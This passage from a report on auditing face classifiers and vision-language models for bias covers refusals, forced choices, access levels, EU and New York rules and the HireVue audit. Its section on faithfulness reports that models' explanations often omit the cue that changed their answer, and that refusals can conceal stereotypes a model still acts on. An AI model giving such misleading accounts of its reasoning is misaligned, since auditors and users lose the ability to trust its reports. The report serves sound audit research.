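| Choose between two versions | Two faces from the same photograph | Men favoured for income, women for perceived safety |
| Choose a salary band or education level | One picture | Higher salary bands for men; the direction for education depended on the model |
| Recommend a salary | One picture, a job title and a short biography | Differences varied with model and occupation |

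An auditor who used only one of these tasks could have been misled about which group a model favours. The size of the effect also depends on the format. In Gemini 2.5 Pro's income comparisons, the model chose one group over the other more than 90% of the time in 79% of the 45 group pairings. But a model that estimated two people's incomes at $80,000 and $79,000 could choose the first person every time, so a consistent choice does not imply a large difference in its estimates.

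When the models also had a biography, the evidence was weaker. Across all occupations, race had a statistically significant effect on Llama's salary recommendations (p < 0.001), but not on GPT-5's (p = 0.055) or Gemini's (p = 0.47). Gender had no significant overall effect in any of the three. But combining occupations can hide effects that go in opposite directions, and Gemini's recommendations for cooks differed by race (p < 0.001) and gender (p = 0.007).

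The instructions also differed. The pairwise prompt asked the model to "approximate how people in society might intuitively judge others", even if the result was a stereotype. A strong preference on that task shows that the model can reproduce the stereotype, but not that it applies it when recommending a salary. Because the tasks differed in both instructions and format, the study can't show which of these changed the results.

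DeepSeek-VL2 often chose the same option for every face in the multiple-choice task, so its answers barely differed between groups. An auditor who looked only at those differences might have called it the fairest model.

### Questions that a face cannot answer

*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) asked eight models 69 questions about hiring, law enforcement and healthcare for each of 1,505 real faces. Some questions stated the relevant facts, for example that a candidate was qualified, and an answer counted as sound if it followed them. Others asked for something a face can't show, such as whether the person was a doctor or a nurse, and the sound answer was "Cannot tell".

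The table shows six of the eight models. "Unsupported answers" is the share of questions about roles or conditions, such as doctor or nurse, on which the model chose an answer other than "Cannot tell". The next column shows the largest difference in that share between groups, and the last shows the share of free-text answers that another AI model flagged as biased.

| Model | Sound answers | Unsupported answers | Largest group gap | Biased free text |
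|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 93.8% | 5.4% | 7.1 points | 12.2% |
| InternVL3 | 88.1% | 7.8% | 2.8 points | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.1% | 6.9% | 4.4 points | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 65.8% | 31.9% | 8.1 points | 11.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 35.0% | 82.2% | 9.3 points | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 21.9% | 99.0% | 0.7 points | 14.6% |

Llama-3.2-Vision had the smallest gap between groups because it made unsupported judgments about nearly everyone. Khazaie and colleagues conclude that such judgments are a bigger problem than unequal treatment. But their measure of soundness doesn't distinguish harmless answers from harmful ones. If the question is whether someone poses a security threat, "No" and "Yes" count as equally unsound.

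They also warn that a small gap in percentage points can be a large ratio. InternVL3 gave adverse answers, such as "Sick" or "Urgent", to 0.1% of healthcare questions about Asian faces and 0.9% of those about Black faces, a gap of 0.8 points but a ninefold difference. The model was asked six such questions about each of 171 Asian and 353 Black faces, so it gave about 1 and 19 adverse answers respectively. One more about an Asian face would roughly halve the ratio. The study gives no confidence intervals.

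The free-text results need similar caution because several questions asked the model to explain how someone might misjudge the person in the picture. An accurate description of other people's prejudice could be flagged as biased.

*StylisticBias* and *FairLens* both tested Qwen3-VL-8B. In *FairLens*, the model chose "Cannot tell" on about two thirds of the questions about roles and conditions. The questions differ between the two studies, but this suggests that a forced choice can lead a model to make judgments it would often avoid if it could decline to answer.

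### When the model refuses

Dropping refusals can bias an audit. If a model refuses mainly when its answer would be unfavourable, the remaining answers will look more favourable than the full set would have. The face-only study discarded 19.2% of its pairwise comparisons, mostly because of refusals, and 35% of those about perceived safety. The share of safety comparisons it kept differed between racial groups by about 11 percentage points.

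An auditor can calculate how much the missing answers might matter. If a share r is missing and a proportion p of the remaining answers favour one group, the proportion for all comparisons lies between

(1 − r)p and (1 − r)p + r.

If women win 60% of the remaining comparisons and 35% of all comparisons are missing, women's overall win rate could be anywhere from 39% to 74%, so the audit can't show which gender the model would favour overall. These limits come from assuming that women would lose or win every missing comparison, and the real uncertainty may be smaller.

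Models may refuse questions about some groups more often than others. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *VISTA*, asked six models identical questions about pictures of people from five groups. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of the questions about Asian people, and refusal rates varied from 0% to 65% across groups. The test used only ten generated pictures per group, but the gaps between groups for Phi-3.5-Vision and Qwen2-VL persisted with ten real photographs per group. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) studies unequal refusals of written requests that name the group. In *VISTA*, the questions were identical, so the difference has to come from the images. In a hiring tool, such a difference could mean that some applicants more often get no assessment.

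A model that refuses to answer may still have a stereotype. Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, asked models from Google and OpenAI whether people in generated portraits were gay or straight. Both consistently refused, usually replying that appearance can't show sexual orientation. They also refused more than 90% of requests to say which of two people was more likely to be gay.

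Yet the same models often agreed to edit a face to make the person look "gay" or "straight". After five tries, OpenAI's model still refused 17% to 30% of these requests, depending on the collection of faces, and Google's refused almost none. OpenAI's model refused "gay" more often than "straight", and sometimes refused a request that it accepted on another try. Datta and colleagues then trained networks to tell the "gay" versions from the "straight" ones, with 83% to 88% accuracy. Accuracy was close to 50% when both sets came from the same kind of request. The models therefore made consistent visual distinctions that their refusals had hidden, although this doesn't prove that the models would use these distinctions to judge a real photograph.

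Researchers also disagree about whether a refusal is a success or a missing result. *CSR-Bench* (2026) treats refusal as the right response to a request to judge someone's competence or suitability for a job from appearance alone, whereas *StylisticBias* tries to prevent refusals. An auditor can first use the product's normal wording and count refusals for each group, then force a choice to find out which cues would affect an answer. *FairLens* counts any reply that fits none of its options as unsound. This may partly explain why GPT-5.2 did worse on hiring questions, where the right answer was usually "Yes", than on legal ones.

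### Do the stated reasons match what changed the answer?

A model's explanation may sound plausible and still leave out the cue that affected its answer. An auditor can test for this in three steps:

1. Ask the same question about two pictures that differ only in the cue.
2. Select the pairs in which the answer changes in the direction expected from the cue.
3. Check whether the explanation gives the cue as a reason, mentions it but dismisses it, or leaves it out.

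The second step has to allow for random changes. Suppose that adding lipstick changes 30 answers from "incompetent" to "competent" and 10 the other way. McNemar's test gives

χ² = (30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10,

or p ≈ 0.002, so lipstick probably matters. But random changes should occur about equally in both directions, so up to about 10 of the 30 expected changes may be random too. An explanation that omits lipstick isn't necessarily wrong in those cases. Repeating the question with an unchanged picture shows how often answers change by themselves.

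Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, applied this test to the reasoning that models write before answering. In their main experiment, models had to identify which of two objects in a picture was closer to the camera. The researchers added misleading cues, such as a written hint or a thicker box around one object, and used GPT-4.1 to sort the explanations.

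Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering often cited a hint in the text of the question. They cited the same kind of hint less often when it was part of the image, and almost never cited the thickness of the box or the objects' positions. Other models rarely cited any of the cues, even when the cues had a large effect.

In the same study, models had to say whether people in CelebA photographs had blond hair. The researchers compared blond women and non-blond men with blond men and non-blond women, for whom gender is a misleading cue. Many explanations mentioned gender, but none gave it as a reason for the answer. By contrast, every model often cited the background in pictures of birds. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models tend to cite cues that sound like reasonable grounds for an answer. If so, a model that assesses job applicants would be especially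 unlikely to cite race or lipstick.

This evidence is weaker than the main experiment because nobody edited the faces. Blond men may have shorter or darker hair than blond women, so a model could do worse on them because of their hair, and an explanation that doesn't mention gender could be correct. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the researchers also saw only a summary of the reasoning, which may have left out a cue in the full version.

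The face-only study did edit the faces, but it checked the explanations only briefly. When models had to justify their answers, 57% of the reasons for salary bands and 65% of those for education levels referred to context, such as clothing or background. The context was nearly the same in all ten versions of a photograph, so it can't explain why the answers differed between versions, though it could explain why the model chose a high or low band for all ten. Asking for a reason also changed 14% of the salary answers and 18% of the education answers, although the overall distributions stayed almost the same. An auditor should therefore test the product with explanations switched on if customers use it that way.

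*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) starts from the model's explanation instead. If a model identifies an object as a tennis racket and gives its strings as the reason, an image editor replaces the strings with a solid surface and the model answers again. The answer may stay the same if other evidence supports it, but the new explanation must no longer cite strings. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of six models, passed about 60% of these tests, and the others passed 44% to 57%.

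A failure doesn't prove that the original explanation was false, because the model may not have noticed the edit. A pass means only that the test found no contradiction. The pictures showed everyday scenes, traffic and arrangements of objects, so the pass rates may not apply to judgments of faces. The method also edits only the features that the explanation mentions, so a face audit would miss the effect of lipstick if the model never cited it. The test that starts from a suspected cue can catch this.

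For some questions, the only evidence so far comes from text. Balasubramanian and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered a language model's written reasoning to see whether its answer depended on it. They also ran their own text-only tests with cues of varying subtlety. Reasoning models mentioned cultural references and marked answers somewhat more often than other models did, but both kinds rarely revealed that they were following a pattern in which the correct answer always came first. This result is at best indirect evidence of how a model would explain its response to a subtle facial feature.

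Another approach is to ask a model to predict its own answers. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) has a model state what it would answer if one of its inputs, such as the image, were missing or restored, and then makes that change. An auditor could similarly ask whether the model would still call a woman competent without her lipstick, and then show it the edited portrait. The paper acknowledges the objection that such tests measure a model's self-consistency and don't reveal the computation behind its answer. But a wrong prediction still shows that the model's account of its own behaviour is unreliable for that cue.

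## Access to the system and what an audit report may claim

An auditor's access to a system determines which tests are possible, and therefore what the audit report can claim. Anyone with an account can submit an edited portrait to a commercial vision-language model, but reading the model's embedding of it requires the developer's cooperation unless the weights are public. The same is true of most commercial face classifiers.

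### Levels of access

| What the auditor gets | Tests it permits |
|---|---|
| Categories only | Error rates by group; edited or generated photographs, counting changed answers |
| Scores as well | Effects too small to change an answer; more detailed occlusion maps; error rates at other thresholds |
| Model weights | Gradient heat maps, probes, concept vectors and sparse autoencoders; changing a feature inside the model |
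| Training photographs and labels | Correlations between cues and labels; labelling mistakes; retraining on a different selection, if the auditor also has the training code |

An auditor with the weights can also run all the tests in the first two rows. Training data is separate because a company can share it without sharing the model.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. Black-box access lets an auditor submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access is full access to the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

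### Is query access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can submit only a tiny fraction of all possible photographs, so finding no failure is weak evidence about the rest. A company that knows the test can correct the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault. Queries also don't let the auditor test one part of a product separately. IBM's researchers, for example, could not restrict Watson's gender service to a face without hair.

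White-box access can also provide evidence that a model does not respond to something. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier can read the user's politics from the model's internal numbers, the model probably isn't doing this. Similarly, if no probe can read lipstick from a face classifier's embedding, that would be useful evidence that the classifier doesn't respond to lipstick, although a probe can miss information that is present.

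*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because queries show how the system actually behaves, whatever its internal design. This helps face audits considerably, since an auditor can use a well-edited photograph to test whether adding lipstick changes a product's answer, without seeing the weights. Much of the evidence that Casper and colleagues cite comes from language models and from searches for inputs that make a model fail. For a face classifier, the weights would mainly help to show how a cue affects the answer, and the training data would help to show why the model learned to use it. An auditor without the weights can study a stand-in model, but has to confirm any finding on the product itself.

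Companies have reasons to limit access. A leaked model could reveal trade secrets or help people misuse it, and training photographs can contain private information. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

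They also describe ways to reduce the risk of leaks. Auditors can run tests on the company's servers without being able to copy the weights, or develop the tests on a mock model and mock data before the company runs them on the real ones. They can also work at the company's offices, as nuclear inspectors do at power plants, under confidentiality agreements like those in financial auditing. Remote access still needs careful design, because some internal results could let someone reconstruct the model.

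Even with more access to a system, an auditor cannot trust every explanation of it. A company can produce explanations that hide the model's reliance on a protected trait, so the auditor should test the company's explanations before accepting them.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats face classifiers differently depending on what they infer and where people use them. The table shows the position in December 2026.

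| What the classifier infers | Status |
|---|---|
| A person's race, sexual orientation, sex life, religion, philosophical convictions, political views or membership of a trade union | Prohibited since 2 February 2025 |
| Emotions in workplaces or education | Prohibited since 2 February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Emotions elsewhere | High-risk, with duties from 2 December 2027 |
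| Ethnic origin or health | High-risk, with duties from 2 December 2027 |
| Age or gender | Not high-risk on this ground |

*Article 5* contains the prohibitions, and *Annex III* lists the high-risk biometric uses. The first prohibition would cover a company that sold a classifier like Kosinski's to sort individuals by political views. It does not cover labelling lawfully acquired image collections, which matters to auditors who sort test photographs by race. Authorities gained the power to enforce the prohibitions in August 2025, but about six months later the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that none had announced any action.

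Gender classifiers, the subject of most of the audits described so far, are outside the high-risk category for biometrics. The European Commission's *Biometrics*, a page of examples, explains that EU data protection law does not count age and gender as sensitive characteristics. A gender classifier can still be high-risk because of its purpose, for example if border authorities use it to assess the risk that a traveller poses. Recruitment software is also on the high-risk list. According to the Commission, organisations that use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation have had to inform the people exposed to it since 2 August 2026.

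The cue a classifier uses could affect its legal status. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude sorting people by clothes or accessories, such as scarves and crosses, from biometric categorisation. A system that infers religion only from a headscarf might therefore fall outside the prohibition, while one that uses facial features would not. If a company relied on this distinction, someone would have to find out which cue its model used. The guidelines were still a draft in May 2026, and their examples don't settle cases such as makeup.

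### Documentation and explanation

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2027 for the uses in *Annex III*. Systems already on sale by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but public authorities and their suppliers must comply by August 2030 regardless.

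Providers of high-risk systems will have to keep technical documentation and have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting bias. Article 13 in the European Commission's amended text requires the instructions to state the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups. The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", any ability the system has to provide information that helps explain its output.

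These provisions cover the size of an error gap, but they don't require a provider to identify the cue that causes it. The duty to correct bias may lead a provider to look for that cue, but the provider could also reduce the gap by moving a threshold. There is also no agreed way to measure the gap yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the official technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it concerns quality management. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports that no single fairness metric is reliable even for face recognition, so the choice of measure matters.

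*Article 86* in the European Commission's text gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects them. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the "main elements" of the decision. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from a European consumer group, argues that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. But an employer that bought a hiring tool may not know which cue lowered an applicant's score. An explanation of one decision also does not explain a gap between groups. The right has formally applied since August 2026, but its practical effect before December 2027 is unclear because the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until then.

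The amended Act also affects who can test for bias. Providers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data, such as race, when it is strictly necessary to detect bias and other data would not be enough. They must delete the data afterwards and may not let other parties access it, which could make it hard to share a labelled test collection with an outside auditor. Providers of other systems, such as an ordinary gender classifier, may do the same under similar conditions, but this provision doesn't require them to test for bias.

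Authorities have stronger powers than independent researchers. For certain systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the EU's AI Office can order access, inspect premises and appoint outside auditors. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain a company's documentation through the authority that supervises it.

### Bias audits of hiring tools

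New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated tools that employers use in hiring. The rules that the city adopted in 2023 call for an independent auditor to compare groups defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by both together. For each group, the auditor computes

impact ratio = (group's selection rate) / (highest selection rate of any group).

For a tool that gives scores, the audit replaces the selection rate with the share of the group scoring above the median. Employers must publish a summary of the results, but the rules set no minimum ratio.

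The impact ratio, which compares the selection rates of two groups, does not measure the size of an error gap or identify its cause. Suppose that 60 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women are qualified for a job. A tool selects the 60 qualified men, but among the women it selects 40 who are qualified and 20 who are not. Both selection rates are 60%, so the impact ratio is 1, even though the tool is wrong about none of the men and 40% of the women.

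US federal guidelines on employee selection treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. This rule of thumb is called the four-fifths rule. The ratio of selection rates can make a gap look small when most people pass. If 99% of men and 80% of women pass, the ratio is 0.81, which satisfies the rule, but the tool rejects women 20 times as often as men.

### The HireVue audit

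HireVue sells software that scores job applicants from recorded video interviews and games. The consultancy ORCAA, led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, audited the software in April and May 2020. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of the product, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. The software scored applicants in eight areas, such as adaptability and teamwork, and ranked them. The highest-ranked applicants went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

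ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff, a client, an AI fairness researcher and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical applicants. It then prioritised their concerns and reviewed HireVue's documentation. It concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

The published report does not give enough evidence to check this conclusion. It describes HireVue's tests for adverse impact, which include the four-fifths rule and a test of statistical significance, but gives no selection or error rates for any group. It says that the models accurately predicted the scores that trained reviewers would have given, or that applicants would have achieved in psychometric tests. If the reviewers were prejudiced, a model that copied their prejudice would count as accurate.

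HireVue also removed variables that were highly correlated with race, gender or age, but only if they did little to predict the outcome, so highly predictive ones could remain. Checking variables one at a time can also miss a combination that reveals a person's group.

The audit did find a cause of one difference. The software set aside about 5% of videos for a human reviewer because they contained too little to score, and the share varied between ethnic groups. HireVue traced much of the difference to very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority applicants gave more often. It closed the gap by having the software score these answers too. The report does not say whether the applicants then received lower scores than a human reviewer would have given them.

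ORCAA's audit report says little about HireVue's facial analysis. Some models had used features such as the way an applicant's face moved. HireVue had begun to remove these features before the audit, but only as each model came up for annual review, so some models in use may still have had them. ORCAA recorded concerns that the features made applicants uncomfortable and that the software would send people with head or face coverings to human review more often. It did not report whether the features contributed to score gaps or what they responded to.

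The privacy group EPIC (2021) filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission about a year before HireVue announced it would stop using facial analysis. EPIC argued that HireVue's claims to measure traits such as "emotional intelligence" were unproven. Removing the visual features made the question of whether HireVue could measure these traits less pressing, but the audit did not answer it.

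ORCAA disclosed other limits of its audit. It did not examine custom assessments, which predict outcomes chosen by the client, such as sales. It relied on HireVue's statement that it had made the promised changes, and HireVue had not yet studied regional accents among native English speakers. ORCAA also warned that the audited use was not necessarily representative of HireVue's business, yet a company announcement carried by Modern Hire called it "a representative use case". People who read only the announcement could easily have thought that the audit covered more than it did.

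HireVue later hired another firm to audit its algorithms under the proposed rules for the New York law. According to HrTech Cube's *HireVue Leads Industry in Fair And Ethical Hiring Practice*, those audits began in January 2023 and covered race, gender and combinations of the two.

### Wording the findings

A report should say which version of the product the auditor tested, when, with what access and on which photographs. Casper and colleagues argue that readers cannot properly interpret an audit without knowing its methods and what access the auditor had. The report should also say where the labels came from and who chose which use of the product to audit.

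The table gives model wording for an invented audit of a gender classifier, with 400 women in each of two groups.

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Error rates on labelled photographs | "The classifier mislabelled 20% of women in group A and 8% in group B, a difference of 12 points (95% interval 7 to 17). We did not establish the cause." |
| Comparison of women with the same hair length | "The gap was 7 points among women with similar hair length. Hair length, or something that accompanies it, may explain part of the overall gap." |
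| Heat maps | "On average, this method assigned the most influence to the mouth. It does not show which property of the mouth mattered." |
| A successful probe, with controls | "The embedding encodes lipstick. We did not test whether the classifier uses it." |
| Tests of a stand-in model | "A different model trained for the same task responded to lipstick. We have not confirmed this for the product." |
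| No unexpected cue found | "We found no further cues. In a check on similar models, the same search identified 14 of 20 planted cues." |
| Edited photographs, with a control edit | "Adding lipstick changed the answer for 12% of women in group A. Recolouring the background changed it for 1%." |
| The same edit in both groups | "Adding lipstick to all the women's photographs reduced the gap from 12 points to 3. The same edit raised the error rate for men from 2% to 9%." |
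| A feature changed inside the classifier | "Raising the lipstick feature by the average difference between faces with and without lipstick raised this model's 'female' score by 0.15. Random changes of the same size raised it by 0.01." |

The claims about edited photographs depend on evidence that the edit changed only the lipstick. If raters noticed that some of the women also appeared to smile, auditors should describe the edit as "adding lipstick, sometimes with a slight smile". The claim about the internal feature needs similar evidence that the feature represents lipstick.

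Even from the result for both groups, an auditor cannot conclude that lipstick accounts for exactly 9 of the 12 points. Adding lipstick to every woman's photograph also changes pictures of women who already wore some, and another edit, such as lengthening the hair, might reduce the same errors. The auditor can report how much this edit reduced the gap on these photographs, but not that the remaining 3 points have a single other cause.

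None of the evidence in the table would support "the classifier is unbiased" or "the classifier does not use race". An auditor who found no significant gap could write, "We found no significant difference in error rates between these groups. With this number of photographs, we could have missed a difference of up to 5 points." The 5-point figure is also invented, and a real report would take it from the confidence interval.
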